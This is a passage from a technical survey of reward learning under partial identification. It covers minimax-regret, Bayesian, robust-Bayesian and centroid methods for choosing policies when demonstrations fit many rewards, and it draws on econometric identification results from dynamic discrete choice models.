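A small example shows how that can go wrong. An agent must reach each of two target states with probability at least ½ within five steps, and only its first action matters. A policy succeeds if it takes the second of two actions with probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. Each candidate reward gives weight ω to the first target and 1 − ω to the second. The maximum-entropy method selects ω = 1, which ignores the second target. The best policy for this reward always takes the second action and fails because it reaches the second target less than a quarter of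 the time. If the set of rewards is large enough, the minimax-regret policy succeeds by taking the second action with a probability in the required range.

The example suits minimax regret unusually well because the task requires a mixture. Planning for a single reward gives no reason to mix, so no reward in the family would reliably produce the required behaviour on its own.

*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) gives general conditions for success. It describes a task by its set of acceptable policies, and a reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Suppose the data allow an aligned reward under which the best return is 10 and every policy with a return of at least 7 is acceptable. If some policy has a regret of at most 2 under every reward the data allow, then so does the minimax-regret policy.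 Its return under the aligned reward is at least 8, so it is acceptable, even if the learner does not know which reward is aligned.

The theorem generalises this argument under three conditions. The set must contain an aligned reward, aligned rewards must separate acceptable from unacceptable policies by a wide enough margin, and a policy that closely imitates the expert must have low regret even under the misaligned rewards in the set. Zhou and Li expect the margin to be wider in tasks with a binary outcome, such as reaching a goal without touching an obstacle. A stricter version of these conditions guarantees a policy that ranks high among the acceptable ones.

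Nobody can verify these conditions in practice, because checking them requires knowing the task. The user also has to set δ by hand. The set may exclude every aligned reward if δ is too strict, or contain so many conflicting rewards that every policy has high regret under some of them if δ is too loose. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow set and adjusting it according to how well the learned policy performs, but this needs an independent way to judge performance.

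In the environment where the expert acted, the guarantee adds little to imitation, because an exact copy of the expert already has a maximum regret of at most t if the demonstrations give the expert's return accurately. Minimax regret can improve on this bound, but it is mainly useful when the expert can't be copied exactly, either because there are few demonstrations or because the environment has changed.

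The training algorithm alternates between three updates:

1. It trains one policy, the antagonist, to maximise the current reward.
2. It trains the protagonist, the policy that will eventually be deployed, on the same reward, using the antagonist's trajectories as well as its own.
3. It changes the reward to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty that discourages scores below δ.

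The antagonist corresponds to the rival g in Regan and Boutilier's formula. Their mixed-integer program finds the best possible rival, whereas the antagonist is a second neural network that only approximates it. If the antagonist performs poorly, the measured lead understates the protagonist's true regret. The search over rewards can also get stuck before it reaches the worst one. A small lead at the end of training is therefore encouraging, but it isn't a bound on regret.

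Zhou and Li tested the method in small grid worlds where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and the positions of objects change in every episode. With ten demonstrations, versions of PAGAR built on two standard imitation algorithms, GAIL and VAIL, learned good policies from less experience than GAIL and VAIL themselves. The VAIL version also learned faster with a single demonstration. In a harder test, the demonstrations came from a grid with one barrier to cross, and the agents then had to learn in grids with more barriers or with four rooms. PAGAR outperformed GAIL, VAIL and another imitation method, IQ-Learn, in the new grids.

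On simulated robots, PAGAR matched f-IRL, an existing method, in fewer training iterations. PAGAR was also combined with RECOIL, an imitation method that learns from a fixed dataset. The table gives average scores over four runs, with the reported spread.

| Robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.9 ± 2.7 | 111.2 ± 0.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 80.8 ± 17.6 | 92.9 ± 0.1 |
| Walker | 108.4 ± 0.0 | 108.4 ± 0.1 |
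| Ant | 113.3 ± 2.8 | 121 ± 5.9 |

The differences for the half-cheetah and the ant are suggestive at best because there were so few runs. The grid-world results are more relevant to partial identification because they test whether a policy still works when the layout changes. But none of the baselines trains on a set of rewards, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from minimax regret. Training against many plausible rewards, chosen at random or by maximin, might also have helped.

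## Putting probabilities on the feasible rewards (2007–2025)

A car company may know that few people enjoy speeding for its own sake. Worst-case rules can use this knowledge only if it is certain enough to remove a reward from the feasible set. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir instead start with a prior probability distribution over reward functions and treat the expert's actions as evidence about which one is true.

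### Planning for the average reward

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward, makes occasional mistakes and follows the same policy throughout. Let Q*(s, a; r) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The expert picks a with probability proportional to exp(c · Q*(s, a; r)), where c measures how reliable the expert is. At c = 0 the choices are random, and a very large c makes mistakes rare. Bayes' rule then gives

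P(r | data) ∝ P(r) · Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, r),

where the product runs over the observed state-action pairs.

The prior can reflect the kind of task. If nothing is known, it can be uniform over rewards within fixed bounds. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, suits problems where most states have rewards near zero. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir use a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. They also show that, when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's heuristic returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, so its preference for rewards with many zeros amounts to a prior belief.

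To choose a policy, one could plan for the most probable reward, but a posterior with several peaks may have most of its probability elsewhere. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the mean reward is the right one to use. With d for the policy's occupancy, the proof takes two lines:

E[J(π; r)] = E[Σ d · r] = Σ d · E[r] = J(π; E[r])

E[R(π; r)] = E[best return under r] − J(π; E[r])

The first line holds because return is linear in the reward. The second shows that the same policy minimises expected regret, as it does under any single prior. An ordinary planner can therefore find this policy from the mean reward.

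Suppose the posterior probability is 0.6 that the driver likes speed and 0.4 that the driver only dislikes being late. On an unhurried trip, the mean reward is 0.6 for driving fast and 0.4 for driving slowly, so the car always drives fast. If the probabilities were reversed, it would drive slowly.

Computing the mean exactly is usually too hard, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a random walk over a grid of rewards. The walk spends more time at rewards with higher posterior probability. They save computation by keeping the current optimal policy and revising it only when a step makes some other action better. With a uniform prior over a small enough box, the number of steps needed grows polynomially with the number of states.

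In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. One simulated expert had stopped learning slightly too early, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. These results support allowing for experts' mistakes, but they provide little evidence about partial identification, because the learned policies ran in the same environments as the experts.

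### Why data never correct part of the prior

For any two rewards,

P(r1 | data) / P(r2 | data) = [P(data | r1) / P(data | r2)] × [P(r1) / P(r2)].

If both rewards predict the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds never change. Observing a thousand late trips would not change the probability that the driver likes speed. Similarly, if the feedback cannot distinguish r1 from r2, the probability of r1 stays at its prior value. Among policies A to D, A has the highest expected return if that prior is above 5/9, and C has the highest if it is slightly below. No amount of feedback can show which side of 5/9 is right.

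Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, sums this up as "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. The data still rule out rewards outside the feasible set. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves that, when the data imply only inequalities, the posterior density falls to zero exponentially fast outside the identified region and stays above a positive constant inside it, provided the region has an interior.

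A Bayesian interval can suggest more knowledge than the data provide. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that, in large samples, a Bayesian interval built from the values with the highest posterior density leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while a frequentist confidence set extends slightly beyond the set's edges. For example, if the reward for driving on mud could be anything from −1 to 1 and the prior is uniform, the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 has a posterior probability of 90%, but it excludes values such as −0.95 that the data give no evidence against.

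The problem gets worse when a policy depends on many unknown rewards. Suppose a route crosses 100 unfamiliar surfaces, each with a reward between −1 and 1, and the data allow any average reward in that range. If the prior makes the 100 rewards independent and uniform, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and a 95% interval runs only from about −0.11 to 0.11. This precision comes entirely from assuming independence. If one hidden fact, such as a weak axle, made all the surfaces bad, the average could easily be −0.8. Ramachandran and Amir recommend independent rewards as the default when no other information is available.

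A prior that links rewards allows some learning about unseen cases. If mud and grass probably have similar rewards under the prior, evidence that the expert avoids grass also lowers the expected reward for mud. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can sometimes identify, in the Bayesian sense, a parameter that is not identified in the frequentist sense. But the data on grass cannot be used to test the assumed link between grass and mud.

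### Treating a designer's reward as evidence

The mean reward doesn't show how uncertain the reward is. A terrain known to be neutral and one that could be wonderful or fatal may both have a mean of zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes a planner avoid the uncertain terrain.

The evidence here is a reward function that a designer wrote by hand, called the proxy. Designers usually test a reward in a few environments, so it may be wrong elsewhere. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that, in the words of *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), "lead to high true utility behavior in the training environment". It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards could have led to the proxy. A true reward that differs from the proxy only on terrain missing from the training environment explains the designer's choice as well as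 a true reward identical to the proxy would.

The experiments take place in a grid world called Lavaland, with target, grass, dirt and lava cells. A designer, Alice, wants a robot, Rob, to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Her training map has no lava, so her proxy reward gives Rob no reliable guidance about the lava on the test map.

Suppose each dirt cell has a reward of −0.1, the direct route crosses two lava cells, and the detour crosses eight dirt cells instead. If the posterior for the reward of a lava cell is uniform between −1 and 1, its mean is 0. A planner that uses the mean reward crosses the lava, because the direct route then totals 0 and the detour totals −0.8. In the worst case, the direct route totals −2, so a cautious planner takes the detour.

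Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried four versions. Rob's features included an indicator for lava in two of them. Alice had not built one for the two harder versions, so Rob had to reason from raw observations, and he avoided the lava there too. This is useful because designers can't list every hazard in advance. But the unforeseen terrain was always harmful, so the tests could not measure how much Rob would lose by being cautious when something unfamiliar is harmless or even valuable.

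*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to compute a cautious policy from sampled rewards. The planner can take the worst reward separately in each state, or the worst total for each trajectory. The state-by-state method can exaggerate the danger, because the planner may combine the worst parts of several rewards that cannot all be true. Another option is to compare each state with baseline features. If dirt is the baseline, the planner measures how much better or worse lava is than dirt under each sampled reward. This fixes the zero point, which is necessary for maximin to distinguish familiar tarmac from dangerous mud.

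### Averaging over the worst outcomes

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), by Daniel Brown and colleagues, gives the user control over the amount of caution. The method, BROIL for short, scores a policy by

λ · (expected return) + (1 − λ) · (conditional value at risk).

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean return over the worst fraction α of the probability distribution. The method maximises expected return when the weight λ is 1, and gives more weight to bad outcomes as λ falls towards 0.

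Policy A returns 10 under r1 and 0 under r2, B returns 0 and 8, C returns 6 and 5, and D returns 5.5 under both. If r1 has probability 0.6 and α is one half, the worst half of C's return distribution consists of a return of 5 with probability 0.4 and a return of 6 with the remaining 0.1, so its mean is (0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.5 = 5.2.

| Policy | Expected return | Mean over the worst half | Score with λ = ½ |
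|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| C | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| D | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

D has the highest score for λ below 0.75, C for λ between 0.75 and about 0.89, and A above that. Randomising between policies does not improve on these choices.

With a finite sample of rewards r₁, …, rₙ that have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, finding the best policy is a linear program:

maximise λ Σ pᵢ · J(π; rᵢ) + (1 − λ) · [σ − (1/α) Σ pᵢ · zᵢ]

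subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − J(π; rᵢ) and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The planner chooses σ, the zᵢ and an occupancy, which determines the returns. At the solution, σ is the return at which the worst share ends, and zᵢ is how far the return under rᵢ falls below σ. For policy C, σ is 6 and the term in brackets is 6 − 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 5.2, as before. Each sampled reward adds only one variable and two inequalities.

The score, like maximin, depends on the zero point of each reward. If every return under r1 is 5 lower, the mean over D's worst half falls to 0.5, while A and C both score 1. Subtracting a benchmark, such as the expert's return under each reward, removes this dependence. Using regret also removes it, and the program stays linear because the best return under each sampled reward is a constant that the planner can compute in advance.

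In Brown and colleagues' experiments, BROIL performed better overall than an existing maximin method and a risk-neutral method. However, BROIL has an advantage because its user can choose λ, and at λ = 1 it becomes a risk-neutral method itself.

The linear program also needs a posterior, which took a lot of computation. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces the linear program with a policy improved gradually through trial and error, and infers the posterior from comparisons between demonstrated trajectories. It reports significant improvements over other imitation methods when limited demonstrations leave the reward very ambiguous.

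### Conditional value at risk as a set of priors

Conditional value at risk starts from one prior, but it is also a form of Gamma-minimax, the rule that judges each option by its worst expected loss over a set of priors. For a prior p,

mean return over the worst share α = min over q of E_q[J(π; r)],

where q can be any distribution over rewards with q(r) ≤ p(r)/α for every r.

The expected return is lowest when q puts as much probability as the limit allows on the rewards under which the policy does worst. The limit for each reward is 1/α times its original probability. Raising the worst share α of the distribution to this limit gives a total probability of α × 1/α = 1, which leaves nothing for the other rewards. The expected return under q is then the mean return over that worst share. For a continuous prior, the limit applies to the ratio of q's density to the prior's.

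With p = 0.6 and α = ½, the limits are 1.2 for r1, which has no effect, and 0.8 for r2. The set therefore contains every prior that gives r1 a probability from 0.2 to 1. C's lowest expected return is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, when r1 has probability 0.2, and B's is 0, when r1 has probability 1. BROIL's mixed objective also fits this description, with a different set of priors. With λ = ½, each prior in the new set is halfway between the original prior and a member of the old set, so the probability of r1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.8.

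At α = 1, the set contains only the original prior. As α approaches 0, the rule approaches maximin over the rewards that the prior allows. A user can move gradually from trusting the prior to ignoring it, but a reward with zero prior probability is always excluded, even if it fits the data perfectly.

A reward with very low prior probability has almost no influence. For the route over 100 surfaces, the mean over the worst 5% of the independent prior is only about −0.12, although the data allow −1. The independence assumption makes the dangerous cases almost impossible, so averaging over the worst 5% is less cautious than a user might think.

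### Fixing only the part of the prior that data can revise

In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, the econometricians Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) split the prior in two so that they could keep the useful part without relying on the rest. The useful part is a prior over φ, the quantities that determine the distribution of the data. For rewards, φ could be the probabilities with which an expert chooses each action. The second part gives the probability of each reward once φ is known. Data revise the first part but not the second, because every reward compatible with the same φ implies the same distribution of data.

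Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for φ. For the second part they allow every distribution that stays inside the feasible set. This gives a set of posteriors, which they summarise in a few ways:

- The lowest probability of a claim is the posterior probability that the claim holds for the whole feasible set.
- The highest probability of the claim is the posterior probability that it holds for at least one member of the feasible set.
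- The possible posterior means of a single number run from the average lower bound to the average upper bound.

Suppose passengers have compared fast and slow trips in dry weather. The posterior for the advantage of driving fast is normal, with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. Nobody has compared trips in the rain, but the designers assume that rain changes the advantage by at most 0.5. The table compares a uniform prior for the effect of rain with the full set of priors.

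| Advantage of driving fast in the rain | Uniform prior | All priors |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Probability that it is positive | 99% | 84% to 100% |
| 90% interval | 0.12 to 1.08 | −0.06 to 1.26 |

The second interval is the narrowest with a posterior probability of at least 90% under every prior for the effect of rain. Unlike the interval from the uniform prior, it includes zero. Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest reporting how much narrower the ordinary interval is, here about 28%. This reduction measures how much information comes from the part of the prior that no data can revise.

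They apply their method to the effect of monetary policy on the economy, and all the 90% intervals they report for the full set of priors contain zero. When the only assumptions concern the direction of certain effects, the usual Bayesian results depend largely on the part of the prior that data cannot revise. The same problem could affect reward learning, where researchers often report a posterior without varying the prior.

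The approach can also reveal misspecification. Under the earlier assumptions, an entropy-regularised driver speeds on at most 73% of late trips. Suppose an analyst starts with a uniform prior on the true frequency and sees speeding on 160 of 200 late trips. The posterior probability that some reward fits is just over 1%, so the analyst should doubt the model.

Giacomini and Kitagawa do not claim that people should always use many priors. If designers do use this set, Gamma-minimax scores a policy by its lowest expected return, which is the average, over the posterior for φ, of the policy's worst return in the feasible set. For regret, the rule minimises the posterior average of the largest regret, which is the criterion of Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide. In the rain example, this average is about 0.008 for driving fast and 1.1 for driving slowly, so the car should drive fast.

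With unlimited data, φ is known and no longer needs to be averaged over, so gamma-minimax becomes maximin or minimax regret over the feasible set. Someone who accepts a prior only where data can correct it therefore ends up with the worst-case rules, which are pessimistic and, in the case of minimax regret, computationally intensive.

Designers often know something about the unidentified part, even if they would not defend an exact prior for it. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) offer a compromise between using a single prior for this part and allowing every prior. They start from one prior and allow others near it. Conditional value at risk works in a similar way but also varies the part that the data identify. The compromise seems more appropriate than either extreme for a company that has good evidence about dry weather but only a rough idea about rain.

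### Reward centroids

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a designer with no prior knowledge at all. The expert's demonstrations come from one environment, and the learner must act in another, perhaps with extra constraints. Lazzati and Metelli regard minimax regret as potentially too conservative and planning for an arbitrary feasible reward as too optimistic. They instead minimise average regret over the feasible set. By the two-line proof above, this means planning for the set's average point, or centroid. (A Chebyshev centre, by contrast, minimises the greatest distance to any member.)

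Feasible sets are usually unbounded, so the average exists only over a bounded part. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior uses a box in which every reward lies between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that this box favours some policies before any of the expert's behaviour has been observed. Suppose a driver can end a trip or continue to a junction and take one of two roads. The four rewards, for ending, continuing and each road, are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Continuing is optimal with probability about 64%, because the driver can pick the better road at the junction. The policy of continuing and taking the left road is optimal with probability 32%, compared with 18% for the policy of ending the trip but taking the left road if the driver ever reached the junction.

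Lazzati and Metelli choose a different bounded set. For an optimal expert, every feasible reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(next state)] + A(s, a).

V(s) is the best total reward available from state s. The advantage, A(s, a), is 0 for the expert's action and 0 or negative for any other. The set includes all rewards for which V and A stay within certain limits, and the limit on V varies with the policy so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards.

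V ranges symmetrically around zero in every state, so it averages to zero and drops out of the centroid. The advantage of each action the expert rejected ranges from some limit −C to 0 and averages −C/2. After rescaling, the centroid gives 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions. In an unvisited state, each of the n actions is equally likely to be the best, so each gets 1/n.

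Lazzati and Metelli derive similar formulas for two kinds of noisy expert, assuming that the expert visits every state. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

| Assumed expert | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes a, otherwise 0 |
| Entropy-regularised | log π(a\|s) |
| Ramachandran and Amir's model | log π(a\|s) − log(probability of the expert's most frequent action in s) |

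The learner can use these formulas without a random walk or the old environment's transition probabilities. If the expert is optimal, the learner only has to see every state that the expert visits. Suppose there are 50 such states, each appears in at least 10% of trajectories, and each trajectory is at least as long as the number of states in the environment. Then 70 trajectories are enough to get the centroid exactly right with 95% probability. In the old environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward if the assumption about the expert is correct.

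The simulations use a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, one for each direction and one for staying put. In the new environment the directions are reversed, so the action for moving right moves the agent left. Planning with the centroid produces behaviour similar to that of a policy that matches the expert's occupancy as closely as possible. Both favour the expert's actions in the states where the expert took them. The occupancy-matching policy gives more weight to states that the expert visited often, while the centroid treats all visited states equally. Lazzati and Metelli present the simulations as illustrations and do not compare regret under a known true reward, so the results can't show whether the expert would have wanted its actions repeated.

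### How much the choice of set and coordinates matters

The centroid's formula does not depend on the exact limits on V and A, which is reassuring. But giving every policy the same volume does not by itself justify the result, because once the expert's policy is known, the learner averages only over rewards compatible with it. The result then depends on how those rewards are distributed, and the volumes belonging to other policies in the visited states no longer matter.

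The important assumption in that part is that V averages to zero. V describes the shaping that demonstrations cannot identify, and it can change the best policy when the transitions change. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that their set may no longer treat policies equally in a new environment. They also note that earlier researchers found that the formula for an entropy-regularised expert could lead to errors there.

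Suppose an expert moves three cells to the right and then stays put. One explanation is that the expert wants to be in the final cell. If the controls are then reversed, so that pressing "left" moves the learner right, a learner with that goal should press "left" three times and stay. The centroid gives a reward of 1 for pressing "right" in each of the first three cells and 1 for staying in the last. With a discount factor of 0.95, the learner gives up three rewards to reach the final cell. With a discount factor of 0.7, it presses "right" in the first cell, moves away from the goal, comes back and repeats this forever. Averaging V to zero attaches the reward to the expert's actions instead of the place they led to, so the learner reaches the goal only if its discount factor is high enough.

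The same difficulty affects any uniform average, because a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another. Suppose the data show only that a driver values a minute at between €0.10 and €0.50, and a toll road saves 10 minutes for €2.50. If the value of a minute is uniform over that range, it averages €0.30, so the time saved is worth €3.00 and the car should take the toll road. But the same range can be written as 2 to 10 minutes per euro. If the number of minutes per euro is uniform instead, the value of a minute averages about €0.201, so the time saved is worth about €2.01 and the car should avoid the toll road.

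Minimax regret doesn't depend on how the analyst describes the set, but it does depend on the unit of reward. In euros, the largest regret is 1.50 for taking the toll road and 2.50 for avoiding it, so the rule favours taking it. In minutes, the largest regret is 15 for taking the toll road, because €2.50 could be worth 25 minutes to the driver, and 5 for avoiding it, so the choice reverses. Lazzati and Metelli make a related criticism of worst-case methods, which also need a bounded set and often use the same box without examining how it biases the result. Demonstrations from an optimal expert do not reveal the scale of the reward, so under any rule a designer has to justify the choice of unit with other information.

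## Working out which rewards fit the data (2016–2026)

Every decision rule discussed so far requires working out which rewards belong in the feasible set. Reward-learning researchers began to map these sets in detail around 2016. Economists had already spent decades on the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people or firms that think ahead choose repeatedly from a short list of actions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economics as an "inference culture", which tries to recover what people want, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", which usually takes the objective as given. This difference helps explain why economists started earlier.

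### Why choices do not reveal payoffs

The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. For each bus, a maintenance manager either keeps the old engine, which costs more to run as its mileage grows, or pays to replace it. The manager weighs present costs against future ones and responds to factors the analyst cannot see.

Suppose at first that mileage doesn't matter, so there is only one state. The manager keeps the engine (action a) with probability 0.8 and replaces it (action b) with probability 0.2. If these probabilities are proportional to exp(reward/β), where the temperature β measures how random the choices are, then

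r(a) − r(b) = β · ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386β.

The choices do not determine the level of either reward. With β equal to 1, rewards of −1 for keeping and −2.386 for replacing fit the choices exactly as well as −10 and −11.386. An optimal expert who always kept the engine would reveal even less, only that r(a) is at least r(b).

With several states, the missing level matters more because each choice affects which state comes next. A model with A actions and X states has A · X payoffs but only (A − 1) · X independent choice probabilities, so one payoff per state is left undetermined. With two actions and 90 mileage bands, for example, there are 180 payoffs and 90 independent probabilities.

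Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not identify payoffs in dynamic discrete choice models. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed what the analyst has to supply to identify them, namely the distribution of the unseen influences, the discount factor, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. Only one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the choices, but if the analyst supplies different values, another set fits just as well. Even a discount factor of 0 can fit, so a manager who plans ahead can behave exactly like one who ignores the future and has different costs.

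Once the analyst has fixed the discount factor and the distribution of the unseen influences, and taken replacement as the reference action, the choices determine how much better it is to keep the engine now and replace it next period than to replace it in both periods. Separating that difference into present and future payoffs takes further assumptions. Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine has a running cost of zero.

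### Forecasts that do not need the missing payoffs

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, ask which forecasts are the same under every payoff function that fits the data. In the one-state example with β equal to 1, suppose the city pays the manager 1 for each replacement. The gap falls from 1.386 to 0.386, and the share of engines replaced rises from 20% to 40%, whatever the level of the rewards. If the city instead covers 10% of the replacement cost, the share rises to 24% when that cost is 2.386 and to 44% when it is 11.386.

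| Change | Do past choices determine the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| A known amount is added to some payoffs | Yes |
| All payoffs grow by the same factor | Yes |
| An action disappears, but states and transitions stay the same | Yes |
| One action's payoffs change by a percentage | No |
| One group takes on all the payoffs of another | Yes if both groups face the same transitions, otherwise rarely |
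| A new action appears | Only if its payoffs and transitions combine those of existing actions in a suitable way |
| The transition probabilities change | Only in special cases |

Researchers who study when firms enter and leave a market often set one kind of cost to zero because they have no data on it. In a simulated market, Kalouptsidi and colleagues set fixed costs to zero, which made the estimated entry costs and scrap values too high. The model still fitted the firms' choices perfectly, but it overestimated how many firms would enter and leave under a percentage subsidy for entry.

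They also compared two models of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. One set some of the costs of switching land use to zero, and the other estimated these costs from land prices. Both predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a change resembling a fertiliser tax.

The last row of the table matters most for reward learning, because a learned reward is often meant for an environment with different transitions. Let F(a) and F(J) be the transition matrices of action a and the reference action J, γ the discount factor and I the identity matrix. The payoffs that fit the data satisfy

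r(a) = M · r(J) + a known term, where M = (I − γF(a)) · (I − γF(J))⁻¹.

When only the transitions change, past choices determine the new behaviour if and only if M stays the same for every action. Few changes of environment meet this condition, but a correct assumption about the form of the payoffs can relax it. For instance, if a firm's profit depends on demand in a known way, an analyst can forecast the firm's response to more volatile demand without knowing its fixed costs.

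A forecast of behaviour also doesn't show how much anyone gains. We can predict how doubling every payoff changes choices, but the gain depends on the level of the payoffs, which the data don't identify. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues therefore compute bounds on quantities such as average welfare, much as Manski did for treatment effects, and use mild extra assumptions to narrow them.

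### What each kind of feedback leaves open

For reward learning, Skalse and colleagues describe the feasible set by listing the changes to a reward that would leave the feedback exactly the same. The best known is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a credit Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

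Suppose γ is 0.9 and the kitchen has a credit of 10, while all other rooms have none. A robot gains 9 when it enters the kitchen and loses 10 when it leaves one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the loss is also 9, so the visit does not change the total. More generally, shaping lowers the return of every policy by the credit of the starting state. It therefore never changes regret, but it changes the worst return. If the credits have no limit, every policy's worst return is minus infinity and maximin cannot rank policies.

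The second change is redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, as in the earlier example of an action that led to place X or place Y with equal chance. The table shows what remains undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data from one environment, assuming the model of the feedback is correct. Trajectories are complete and start from a possible starting state, unless the table mentions fragments.

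| Feedback | Changes to the reward that the feedback cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that leaves the optimal actions the same |
| Softmax or entropy-regularised policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact returns of trajectories | Shaping with no credit in starting states; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal credit in all starting states; any change to unreachable transitions |
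| Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only changes to impossible transitions |
| Perfect comparisons of gambles over trajectories | As for Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories, plus a change of scale |
| Perfect comparisons of trajectories | At least as much as for gambles, and sometimes more |

The bus problem's one free payoff per state is the same ambiguity as shaping's one free credit per state. If the reward can depend on the next state, shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever the transitions, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But many analysts write rewards as functions of state and action only. They then have to average the next state's credit over the old transitions, so the credits no longer cancel once the transitions change.

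To test whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use, let f(r) be the feedback that reward r would produce and g(r) the thing somebody wants to compute from it. The feedback is sufficient if

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂) for all rewards r₁ and r₂.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply essentially the same test to forecasts, with g as the new choice probabilities. In the one-state example, seeing an optimal expert keep the engine is enough to choose between keeping and replacing it. Deciding whether keeping it is worth a fee of 1 requires the size of the gap, which can be calculated from the softmax choices if β is known.

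For planning in the original environment, all the sources in the table pass except perfect comparisons of trajectories, which can fail to determine which gamble is better. Joar Skalse later proved that this exception mostly disappears if the comparisons cover every trajectory that can be written down, including impossible ones, and the discount factor is at least 0.5. Under these conditions, the comparisons determine the reward up to shaping and scale.

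Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each reveals something the other does not. But in a single environment, most common sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward, so a designer who already has a softmax expert's demonstrations may learn little from adding comparisons. Observing the same person in a different environment is more promising.

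### Choosing situations that reveal more

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied what an experimenter could learn about an agent's reward by choosing the environments in which it acts. They showed that if the experimenter can set any transition probabilities, a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover everything about the reward that behaviour could reveal.

A binary search shows why so few experiments can be enough. Suppose each place has a reward, with the best place worth 1 and the worst worth 0. In every other place, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads permanently to the best place with probability p and to the worst place otherwise. An optimal expert stays if the current place is worth at least p. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten rounds determine the value to within about 0.001. The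 experimenter can test every place in the same round by setting a different p in each. Regan and Boutilier's questions use the same kind of gamble, but here the expert answers by acting.

Experimenters usually cannot redesign an environment such as a city's traffic to learn what drivers want, so Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who chooses from a fixed set of environments. Choosing the most informative environment at each step performs within logarithmic factors of the best possible selection.

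In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed that, for an entropy-regularised expert, whose choices are noisy, behaviour under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. Suppose an expert with a temperature of 1 can accept an offer that gives x now and takes away y one step later, or decline it and get 0. If the expert accepts 27% of the time with a discount factor of 0.9, then x − 0.9y = −1. If the expert accepts half the time with a discount factor of 0.8, then x − 0.8y = 0, so x = 8 and y = 10. An experimenter can't set a person's discount factor, but can get the same effect by changing the probability of the later loss.

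Even when a reward can be identified in theory, real data may be nearly useless for finding it if the two situations are too similar. If the first acceptance rate is measured as 29% instead of 27%, the estimate of y falls from 10 to about 9. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the same error would reduce the estimate to about 0, and the offer would appear to have no later downside.

In 2021, Kuno Kim and colleagues gave necessary and sufficient conditions for an entropy-regularised expert's behaviour to identify the reward in a single deterministic environment, along with an efficient way to check those conditions. Regular cycles are one obstacle to identification. Suppose rewards depend only on place, and a task of fixed length always alternates between indoor and outdoor places. Adding 1 to the reward of every indoor place then adds the same total to every trajectory from a given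 start, so the expert's behaviour can't show whether being indoors is better.

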